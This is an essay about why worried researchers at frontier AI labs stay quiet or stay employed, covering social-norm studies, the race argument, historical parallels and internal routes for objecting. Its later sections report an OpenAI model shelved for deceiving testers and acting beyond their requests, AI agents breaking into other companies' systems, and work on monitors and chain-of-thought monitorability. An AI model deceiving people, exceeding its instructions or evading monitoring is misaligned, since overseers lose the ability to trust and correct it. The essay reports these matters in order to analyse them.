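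Kuran's main case was the fall of communism in eastern Europe. Many people who privately disliked their governments had praised them in public, which led citizens to overestimate the governments' support. After the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5 per cent said yes, and 76 per cent, including many who had wanted it, said it had taken them completely by surprise.

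Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for cases where many people share a view but each wrongly thinks that few others do. It can keep a custom going after most people have stopped believing in it. Telling people what the others think may then be enough to change what they do.

*Misperceived Social Norms*, a 2020 paper by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, tested whether married men in Saudi Arabia misjudged each other's views on women working. Husbands there usually had the final say on whether their wives took a job. The economists gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. Each man answered anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others in the room had said yes, with a reward for accuracy.

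About 87 per cent said yes, and nearly three-quarters of the men guessed too low. The economists then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Finally, every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service.

| Outcome | Not told the true figure | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home, 3–5 months later | 6% | 16% |
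| Wife had been to an interview for one, 3–5 months later | 1% | 6% |

The economists chose at random who heard the figure, so the difference in sign-ups is good evidence that the information had an effect. They found no clear difference in how many wives had jobs a few months later, though that is a short time to find one.

The men in Riyadh misjudged what their neighbours believed, but lab researchers may be broadly right about their colleagues, so the result may not apply to AI labs. If people in those circles routinely talk about their fear of extinction at parties, they already know that it is common. Pluralistic ignorance is more plausible at OpenAI, where Coxon found people more guarded than at Anthropic.

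Researchers who know that a colleague fears catastrophe may still misjudge whether that colleague would support slower development, or would back them in public if they called for it. An inexpensive survey of lab staff could test this by copying the Riyadh design, which would mean asking employees for their own view and then asking them to guess the share of colleagues who agree. If they guessed too low, publishing the true figure might lead more of them to speak. Publishing it would change little if they guessed correctly, and anyone who wanted more candour would then have to address the contracts or the fear that keeps staff quiet.

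### How one person can keep 99 quiet

Even if everyone knew what everyone else thought, people might still wait for others to go first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in 1978 by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be speaking before that person will join in.

Suppose 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The employee with threshold 0 speaks regardless of what the others do. That one speaker is enough for the employee with threshold 1 to speak, two speakers are enough for the employee with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have spoken.

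If the employee with a threshold of 1 were slightly more cautious and had a threshold of 2, the employee with a threshold of 0 would still speak, but nobody would be willing to speak second, and the other 99 would stay silent.

The two workforces are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.50 and 49.51. Yet a reporter who visited both would describe the first as a company in revolt and the second as one eccentric objector among 99 contented colleagues.

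In general, if F(n) is the number of people whose threshold is n or lower, and n people are speaking now, then F(n) will be speaking at the next step. Speech stops spreading when F(n) equals n. In the first workforce, F(n) is n + 1 until everyone has spoken, so each step adds one speaker. In the second, F(1) is 1, so speech stops spreading with one speaker, even though F(n) is n + 1 at every level from 2 to 99.

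If any second person had spoken, the rest would therefore have followed. Suppose one of the silent 99 resigns and, with less to lose, speaks without waiting for anybody. Two people are now speaking, so the employees with threshold 2 speak too, and everyone else follows in turn, even though nobody's opinion of AI has changed.

Silence at a lab reveals very little about what its staff believe. A person's threshold for speaking out depends on how worried they are and how much they have to lose, so a terrified researcher with a mortgage and a visa may have a higher threshold than a mildly concerned colleague with neither. Silence is equally poor evidence that staff are secretly afraid, because employees who think the danger is nonsense would also stay quiet.

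The model also treats every speaker equally, though a post from the head of alignment science probably has more influence than one from a new recruit. Nobody has measured the thresholds at any lab, so someone can always choose thresholds afterwards that fit whatever happened.

### Was September 2026 a preference cascade?

A preference cascade is a rapid spread of open dissent, in which each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, used the term for the response to Coxon's thread, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. The blogger paddo agreed with the description and thought it explained why the thread spread so widely. When earlier researchers resigned with a warning, their former colleagues mostly kept quiet, but this time people still employed at the labs confirmed the story within hours.

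Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. By comparison, Jan Leike's announcement of his resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, in which he said that safety had taken a back seat to products, had 6 million. Mrinank Sharma's announcement of his resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million.

Those numbers measure the audience, though, and in a preference cascade the speakers must have kept a view private and then expressed it publicly because others had. Several of the most prominent speakers don't fit that description.

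Hubinger had been posting similar warnings for years. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) quotes a 2022 talk in which he guessed what a model would do if it thought it could kill people: "it just murders us". Pachocki's essay also came out before the thread. Dario Amodei, who told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", had signed the extinction statement in 2023. In 2025, less senior researchers from several labs argued under their own names on a public forum about whether safety staff should call for a halt, and at least one who worked on capabilities at Anthropic described the world's approach to AI as reckless.

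Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, is a poor example of preference falsification. He wrote that "for the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast", but he posted this a few hours before Coxon's thread, so he can't have been responding to it. He was also describing a new doubt, whereas preference falsification would require an old one he had been hiding. Researchers who changed their minds over the summer, after AI agents broke into other companies' systems, could voice worry at around the same time without having hidden anything or copied each other.

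The cascade account fits less senior employees better. Dozens of employees across the industry publicly supported Coxon in the days after his thread, and many of them were clearly responding to him. Two members of OpenAI's safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. Some of these people may never have said so in public before, but nobody seems to have checked. It would not be difficult to list everyone who posted in support, search each person's talks and posts from before 8 September, and count how many had already said something as strong. If a large share had not, that would support Mowshowitz's description.

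Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, offers another explanation for the thread's reach. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) compares earlier public attitudes to damp ground, where people had struck matches for years and the matches went out. By September, the attack on Hugging Face and a run of impressive AI results had dried the ground, and Coxon happened to strike the next match. Newton gives a similar account and admits that the post made little impression on him at first because he had heard it all before. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) also starts from the fact that the message was not new.

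The figures fit Lambert's explanation somewhat better than paddo's. When Newton wrote, Coxon's post had 159 million views. Hubinger's reply, the best-known endorsement of the thread, had 41 million, so it can't have accompanied most views of the thread, though it probably helped persuade journalists that the story was serious. Coxon had also given an interview to The Wall Street Journal, which, as paddo notes, published it 18 minutes before the thread went up.

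Much of the concern that seemed to emerge suddenly in September had therefore been public for years, but few people outside the field had noticed. The main change was probably that more outsiders began paying attention. To a lesser extent, some researchers also spoke up because others had, mainly staff whom nobody had been watching.

That cascade may not have spread far beyond the most prominent researchers. In October, *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) carried a report on researchers who were outspoken online and had repeatedly clashed with company strategy. It described them as a "small cadre", some of them among the most highly paid and sought-after scientists in the world. Labs are especially reluctant to lose such people, so they risked less than most by speaking out. Their outspokenness shows little about whether an ordinary engineer feels any freer to speak.

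Kuran also warned that pressure can change direction. After the revolutions of 1989, some people who had been comfortable under communism found it convenient to say they had opposed it. An Anthropic employee who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand might now find that awkward to admit, with so many colleagues saying publicly that they are frightened. If so, posts from after September could overstate the concern inside the labs, which the earlier quiet had understated.

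### When speaking seems pointless

Researchers may also keep quiet because they think speaking would achieve nothing, even if no contract or manager prevented them. Famous scientists and the labs' own chief executives have already said that AI might kill everyone, and it is hard to see what another employee would add. A public call to stop would probably go unnoticed. If people did notice, it might irritate the colleagues the researcher hopes to influence.

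Someone who reasons like this isn't necessarily misrepresenting anything, and might answer honestly if asked. They may also not want to call for a halt because they think it is politically impossible or a bad idea. Critics who treat every quiet safety researcher as a coward tend to overlook these possibilities.

When lab employees stay quiet because they expect no response, they give outsiders less reason to respond. Outsiders draw conclusions from that silence. A legislator who hears chief executives talk about extinction, and sees their staff working as usual, may reasonably decide that nobody there means it. An employee who says "I work here, and I would rather all of us stopped" gives the legislator evidence that someone at the lab is worried, which another warning from a retired professor cannot do.

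If Lambert is right, the people who thought their warnings would go unheard were largely correct until the summer of 2026, when that changed with little notice. Coxon doesn't seem to have expected the change either, as Lambert describes him as "totally unaware of what was going to come".

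## Why do worried researchers stay?

Researchers who think speaking out would achieve nothing still have to decide whether to keep doing the work. Those who explain why they joined or stayed at a lab often begin with the race argument. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) recalled that he joined Anthropic in 2024 because he thought the world would be better off if the people building human-level AI understood its risks and were "willing to take costly action to avoid them". He came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, then left in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better.

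Other reasons for staying depend less on the employer's merits. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024), staff at the careers charity 80,000 Hours say they have heard people argue that doing harmful work at a lab makes no real difference because "someone else would have done it anyway". They find this unconvincing, since a lab that offers someone a job presumably expects them to do it better than the next candidate.

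Safety researchers have a more specific reason to be at a lab. According to the guide, they may get "access to stronger models, more compute, more experimental infrastructure" than they would outside, and some of the work barely exists elsewhere. For example, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced he was leaving a grant-maker to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Employees may also hope to restrain a reckless decision. 80,000 Hours thinks they can become part of a company's "conscience", especially at a small company, but advises against taking a job mainly for that reason.

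Money is another reason to stay. 80,000 Hours knows of people who stayed longer than they thought they should because of "golden handcuffs", meaning high pay that rewards long service. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). If it goes public at close to the reported $2 trillion, shares it promised to an employee in May could roughly double in value before they vest. Vendrov (2026) wrote in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* that a "fear-greed complex" had paralysed him at the company three years earlier.

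Some people also stay because they think the benefits of AI justify the risk. Dario Amodei argued in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay could mean up to 60 million more deaths if AI would have prevented them all. With some 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Even on this generous assumption about AI's benefits, and counting only people alive now, delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point a year. Somebody who puts the risk at 10 per cent and expects steady progress in alignment research would probably accept that trade, but somebody who thinks researchers can learn little about alignment until they have stronger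 models might not.

Only some of these reasons are about reducing the danger. Employees who stay to keep a careful lab in front, study its models or restrain its managers are trying to reduce it, even if they are mistaken about how well this works. The fact that someone else would otherwise do the job can at most make doing it harmless, and isn't a positive reason to do it. Pay and interesting work can explain why someone stays, but they are unrelated to the danger.

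Most people probably have several of these reasons at once, and may not know which one is keeping them there. They can test a reason by imagining that it no longer applied. A researcher who says they stay for access to unreleased models, but would immediately find another reason to stay if the lab withdrew it, probably isn't staying mainly for the access.

### The race argument, step by step

The race argument justifies a careful lab in racing only if its rivals are determined to carry on regardless and are considerably more dangerous. The lab must also stay careful once it is ahead, and its participation must not speed everyone up by much.

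Several companies are close to the frontier, so any one of them can reasonably doubt that the rest would stop. Stanciuc called this a trap. But the rivals may be continuing partly because they expect the careful lab to continue. Axios took a July 2026 letter, which sought the US government's help in pacing development, as a sign that other labs increasingly shared Anthropic's worry about speed. Nobody can tell a lab that would race even if the others stopped from one that races only because they do, without offering a deal that each side could check.

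The claim that rivals are more dangerous is awkward because the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all motivated in large part by worry about who would otherwise develop powerful AI first. They can't all have been right that theirs was the safest company, though one of them may be. The pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) concedes in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a mostly critical essay, that Anthropic's models are plainly less misaligned in ordinary use than OpenAI's.

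The best reply is that ordinary use reveals little about superintelligence. Hubinger has said that Anthropic has no plan for aligning such a system. If nobody knows how to align one, a careful company may be almost as likely to fail as a careless one, so having the careful one lead would gain little. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

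A lead also has to be long enough to be useful. CA23 reads Anthropic's strategy as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research, but estimates that the lead would be less than a month. If the remaining alignment work needs a year, a month's pause would cover about a twelfth of it.

Anthropic would also have to be willing to pause. It once pledged to halt development if it could not control the risks, but has since removed that pledge, as The Straits Times' *‘They're playing with our lives’* (2026) noted. Critics see this as a broken promise, but it also follows from the race argument, because a company that thinks falling behind is dangerous will keep finding reasons not to pause alone. Zarkesh similarly wrote that staff who think Anthropic will do more good than its competitors find it easier to justify compromising on safety to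 keep it ahead. He said he was disturbed by how high the bar had become for any decision that might make it fall behind.

In Anthropic's defence, it has made some sacrifices, which are better evidence of restraint than a statement of values. According to a summary of the letter by 凤凰网科技, Zarkesh credited the company with bringing in outside evaluators and delaying the pretraining of its next model.

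Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic speeds up the race it joined to make safer. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capability research, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually saw pushing ahead as desirable. He argued that its progress pressures OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. It may also help Chinese developers through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

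The earlier example used invented risks of 10 per cent with the careful lab leading and 20 per cent with the rival leading, and assumed the same pace in both cases. If the rival would move more slowly without a competitor, the extra time would have to cut its risk by more than half for dropping out to be safer, which is a lot to expect from a few months. If the rival's risk is only 12 per cent, a cut of just more than a sixth is enough. Doubts about the pace therefore weaken the race argument most when combined with doubts about how much worse the rivals are.

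Defenders answer that a leading lab can push others to adopt good practices as well as to rush. 80,000 Hours says Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy appears to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within about a year. It also warns that slowing down now could make later progress more abrupt, because the supply of computing power would keep growing and developers could then use it all at once.

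Coxon's objection that no private company should launch this gamble would still apply even if all four conditions held. Amodei published an essay on pacing development four days after Coxon resigned, saying that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The blogger paddo observed that Anthropic would still be setting its own pace, with outside evaluators watching, and concluded that Coxon and Amodei agree about the danger but disagree about "who gets to hold the wheel".

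### The argument over safety jobs

People worried about AI have argued for years, mostly on the Effective Altruism Forum, about whether to take jobs at the labs. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of an AI safety training programme, wrote privately to 80,000 Hours to object that its job board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic as safety work. Some were for IT support or general software engineering. The charity removed one listing, and nine months later Ellen published the complaint.

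Ellen argued that the board steered idealistic people towards companies that were speeding up a dangerous race, without warning them about the companies' records. Ellen also thought that safety staff could not keep up with the growth of the models, and that their presence helped the labs look responsible, attract more recruits and fend off stricter rules.

One defender asked whether it would be better if nobody at the labs worked on safety. Another thought that even a ceremonial safety job might be useful, because the person holding it would know what was going on, could report flagrant recklessness, and might make capability researchers more cautious just by having lunch with them. Ellen called whistleblowing the crux, and had some hope that safety researchers at labs would do more good than harm if they proved willing to expose bad practice.

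Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, has argued that nobody should work for the labs. A sympathetic reader thought her advice assumes that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will sway their judgement, and that they overestimate their influence on colleagues compared with their colleagues' influence on them. Another reader thought the advice was overstated and probably harmful, and disliked its forceful rhetoric.

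One defender of working at the labs considered most capability researchers confused or callous, but still wanted some worried people among them. The defender feared that the most worried would leave first and the teams would grow more complacent. A critic replied that labs would convert more of these recruits than would ever blow the whistle. The defender accepted that risk, because one whistleblower might do far more good than several converts would do harm. Neither had figures for how many recruits become converts or whistleblowers.

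Speaking up can be hard even at companies outside AI. In a comment on a forum copy of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, one reader described reporting a bullying manager at News Corporation at 23. At first, nobody would back the complaint. The company eventually fired the manager, but the reader quit as soon as the investigation ended. Another reader had successfully represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute, but afterwards kept quiet for fear of retaliation.

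*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post against working at the labs, argues that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds of a good outcome by much. The post treats this as a reason not to join, though the same thought often reassures people who already have the job. It adds that a researcher who did discover something important about alignment might be bound by an agreement not to share it outside the company.

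80,000 Hours thinks some alignment, governance and security jobs at frontier labs are among the most useful anywhere. It recommends against most other roles, including research to make models more capable, unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership and structures enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed. It advises people who join to keep friends and savings outside the company so that they are able to quit.

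More recently, the charity 80,000 Hours told lab staff in *What should you do next?* that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". It gave three examples from OpenAI. Current employees' objections to the company's political activities led it to make clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung left for a senior post at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo left to found a forecasting group. Staff can therefore follow the charity's advice to use their influence whether they stay or leave.

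### Does working at a lab change people's minds?

Both sides of the forum debate make claims about how labs affect their employees' opinions, but nobody appears to have tested them by following a group of recruits. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted for its guide warned that colleagues could change a newcomer's mind through social influence alone. The charity thought a complete reversal unlikely because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks, and added that colleagues may also persuade people with good arguments.

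A 1951 factory study suggests that a job can change opinions quickly. The psychologist Seymour Lieberman surveyed workers at an appliance factory in the American Midwest and returned about a year later, when 23 of them had become foremen and 35 had become union stewards. He compared them with workers who had started with similar views and kept their old jobs. The new foremen had grown more favourable to management, and the new stewards, to a lesser degree, more favourable to the union. Eight of the foremen later returned to the shop floor because of a recession, and their opinions largely reverted. The groups were small and the subject was labour relations, but the design is much better than that of any study available for AI labs.

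Zarkesh's experience resembles that of the demoted foremen. According to 凤凰网科技's summary, he realised only after leaving how much motivated reasoning had shaped his judgement, and thought such biases were harder to see among clever, well-meaning people who shared them. But he had also had hundreds of conversations with people in AI safety, the media and other labs in the three months since leaving, so he may have either corrected a bias or absorbed the opinions of new colleagues.

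Samuel Marks has remarked that Anthropic's senior staff are the most worried, which suggests that lab work doesn't simply make people complacent. It could still change employees in a subtler way, making them more afraid of AI and also more convinced that their own company must build it first. Researchers can also keep their views but stop acting on them. In his resignation letter to Anthropic colleagues, quoted by Global News, Mrinank Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

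A better study would survey people who had accepted a lab's offer before they started work, then every year afterward, even if they left. Separate questions would cover how dangerous they thought AI was and whether they thought their lab should race. Candidates who had turned down similar offers would make a useful comparison, although they would probably differ from the recruits in other ways.

### Joseph Rotblat at Los Alamos

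Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had moved to Britain, helped build the atomic bomb but left before it was finished. He found the idea of using his knowledge to make such a weapon "abhorrent", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. But he feared that Germany would build one, and he intended the Allied bomb only as a deterrent. In a passage reproduced in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), he recalled convincing himself that the Allies could stop Germany from using a bomb only by threatening to retaliate with their own.

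In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", Rotblat described what undermined that reason. He was living at Los Alamos with the British physicist James Chadwick when General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, came to dinner in March 1944 and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote that he could not vouch for the exact words, but the remark shocked him because the Soviet Union was then an ally losing thousands of people every day. He also talked with Niels Bohr, who already feared a nuclear arms race between East and West.

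Rotblat stayed for another nine months. *Joseph Rotblat*, a study of his life, quotes him explaining that he was unhappy but could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project long before, and he asked to go home.

The head of intelligence at Los Alamos responded with a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, although Chadwick had given him permission, but the agents had invented conversations on dates that he could easily disprove. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless. He still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, so Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas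 Eve. A box of his research notes and letters vanished on the train to New York, and he never got it back.

Rotblat learned from conversations, some before he left the Manhattan Project and some long after, why colleagues who had also joined because of Germany had stayed. Most often, they told him they were curious whether the calculations were right and wanted to wait for the test before debating the bomb's use. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off the debate until peace. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat wrote that all these colleagues belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most of the scientists on the project were content to let other people decide how their work would be used.

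His departure had no visible effect on the bomb. The project tested one in July 1945, less than seven months after he sailed, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. He could not set a public example either, because his colleagues were not supposed to know why he left. Scientists who stayed and argued had no more success at the time. Leo Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan went unheeded.

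Rotblat's influence came later. He moved into medical physics, helped to found a British association of atomic scientists, and organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition on the good and evil sides of nuclear energy. Through this work he met the philosopher Bertrand Russell, and together they helped bring about the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 to discuss reducing the nuclear danger. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, called him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. But other former Manhattan Project scientists also attended Pugwash, so he didn't have to leave the project to do this later work.

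The comparison with AI is weakest on rivals. Rotblat learned that the feared competitor had dropped out, which settled his question, while an Anthropic employee can see competitors releasing new models every few months. His original reasoning also depended on deterrence. A country that has the bomb can threaten to retaliate against one that uses it, but a lab that builds an uncontrollable system first deters nobody and may cause the disaster itself. Rotblat also worked on a secret wartime weapon for a government that could silence him, whereas Coxon worked on commercial products and explained his resignation to millions of people.

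A better parallel is how easily the colleagues moved from one reason for working on the bomb to the next. Fear of Germany had brought many of them to Los Alamos, and when that fear ended they stayed for the test, or for the war with Japan. Rotblat did not claim to be morally better than them, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

### The officials who stayed during the Vietnam War

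James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, and watched colleagues who doubted the Vietnam War stay in their jobs as it escalated. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) blamed this partly on what he called the "effectiveness" trap. Officials gave way on one issue to keep their influence over later ones. If they resigned, they would lose even a slim chance of preventing something bad. This reason for staying always applies, because there is always a later issue.

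The administration also made its dissenters comfortable. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, became the official devil's advocate on Vietnam once he began to express doubts. His colleagues invited him to speak from time to time, listened, and carried on as before. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt they had given the opposing case a fair hearing. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he too had enjoyed being called his boss's "favorite dove".

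Some doubters ended up defending the war to the public, since their misgivings made them good at soothing critics. One of Thomson's senior colleagues spent three-quarters of his working days writing replies to prominent opponents and meeting delegations of Quakers and academics. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and tried unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. Ellen's complaint that safety staff improve a lab's image is about a similar use of sincere people.

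Albert Hirschman drew on Thomson's essay in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He thought official dissenters lost power because everyone knew in advance what they would say and could discount it. To keep voicing their dissent, they had to behave as members of the team, which meant giving up their strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

Thomson allowed that the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept quiet or left sooner, though nobody can test this. American officials also had fewer places to go than AI researchers do. Thomson noted that, unlike British ministers, they had no parliamentary back benches from which to continue the argument after resigning. A researcher who leaves a lab can keep working on the same problem at a government institute or a non-profit.

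One remedy for the problem Hirschman described, suggested in the discussion of Elmore's advice, is for researchers who join a lab to say publicly which decisions would make them consider leaving and which would make them leave. Their managers would then have some reason to believe a threat to resign, and the researchers would find it harder to put off the choice until the next issue.

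## Can researchers change a lab by speaking up while employed there?

Researchers at a frontier lab can sometimes argue from a test result, whereas the officials who doubted the Vietnam War mostly had only their own judgement. The company may also have promised in writing to consider such results before it releases a model. Researchers can take an objection to several people besides their manager, though most of those people don't have to act on it.

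### Where a researcher can take an objection

Arguing with a manager is the quickest route. It may win an extra test or a better experiment, but a manager with a deadline can say no. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule. In late October, OpenAI announced that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. Nobody has shown that the two employees had asked for the same monitors, but they had found the right problem before the break-in.

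Labs also have formal checks before a release. At OpenAI, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes a recommendation, senior managers decide, and a board committee can delay the release. Ordinary researchers have no vote, but the people who vote rely on tests that researchers designed and ran. A researcher who finds a serious fault can therefore help stop a release without persuading anyone that superintelligence is dangerous.

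The people and teams behind these checks change often. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, only two of the five staff experts originally on the board committee were still in similar jobs at OpenAI by April 2025. Sam Altman had left the committee in September 2024, which made it more independent of management. More worrying, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company broke up a central team in 2026 during a wider drive to cut distractions.

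An internal hotline suits a complaint that the company has broken its own rules, because someone then has a duty to look into it, though they don't have to agree with it. Anonymity offers little protection in a small team. If only six people saw a test result, a manager has only six suspects.

The board has more power than anyone else inside a company because it can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but took him back within days. Ordinary researchers rarely meet directors, and approaching them over a manager's head can be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that OpenAI had given him a formal warning after he sent some directors a memo about the company's weak security against foreign spies. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking. By his account, the leak was a planning document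 he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal.

Outside evaluators can publish findings under their own names, which makes the findings harder for a company to suppress, but they depend heavily on what the company shows them. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reports that the company may have limited two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, in their audit of the Hugging Face attack. An employee who knows the systems can help evaluators by telling them what to ask for.

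Regulators can often compel a company to hand over documents, so a researcher who tells them which documents exist may achieve more than one who publishes an essay. Journalists can pressure a company within hours, but a researcher who gives them confidential material has little legal protection in the United States.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence that safety work inside a lab can change its plans. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it.

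Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons for shelving the model, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had shown what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond what testers had asked of it without checking back for further directions.

It is unclear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but under OpenAI's procedures the Safety Advisory Group could have recommended it, senior managers could have made it themselves, or the board committee could have insisted on it. There is no public evidence that employees had to fight for it. The known reasons for the decision are test results, so the episode shows the influence of people who design and run tests more clearly than that of people who object.

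OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that month. Coxon had resigned less than three weeks earlier, and members of Congress were asking about the attack on Hugging Face. Customers also dislike software that deceives them and does things they didn't ask for, so the fault was a commercial problem as well as a safety one. GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old, which made it easier to skip the next version, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Shelving the skipped version therefore set the company back, but probably only by weeks.

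A harder test would be a model that was excellent to use but made safety staff uneasy for reasons customers would never notice, such as its reasoning becoming hard to monitor. OpenAI has at least accepted that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe whether the model was "in the company" or with users. According to a letter from House Democrats that Constantin describes, OpenAI had also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models by the end of October.

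### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October, three days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it independently.

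OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several policy violations, but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the attack. After the three published a letter on 8 October, OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described (The News International, *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid 'suspicious' exit claims*, 2026).

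The researchers' accounts are much more detailed. In the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny engaging with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. In posts on X, they give the reasons they say they received.

| Researcher | Reason for dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
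| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. Directors and executives knew, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |

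Balesni's project concerned a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. Developers can read this text for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't, but new model designs may make the text less informative or remove it. Persuading rival companies to avoid such designs requires talking to people outside OpenAI about subjects OpenAI keeps secrets about. Korbak faced the same difficulty with METR, because evaluators who know only what a company is willing to publish can do only a limited audit.

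The letter also denies two rumours. The three say they did not leak the details behind a September article in The Information about a less monitorable design for OpenAI's models, and that the article harmed their work. They say they had also heard allegations about a shared memo intended for the board, but that nobody at OpenAI ever raised this with them.

According to further reporting later in October, OpenAI had inspected the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood at the time, were set to delete automatically. Redwood was one of the organisations to which OpenAI had given information about the attack, so contact with someone there was not strange in itself. An employer could reasonably worry about disappearing messages, since they leave no record of what was shared. But the lack of a record doesn't show that the researchers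 shared secrets, and they maintain that they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the case and asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. According to Constantin, they also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a firing offence. They set a deadline of 13 November. The letter did not oblige the company to reply, and its signatories belonged to the minority party in the House.

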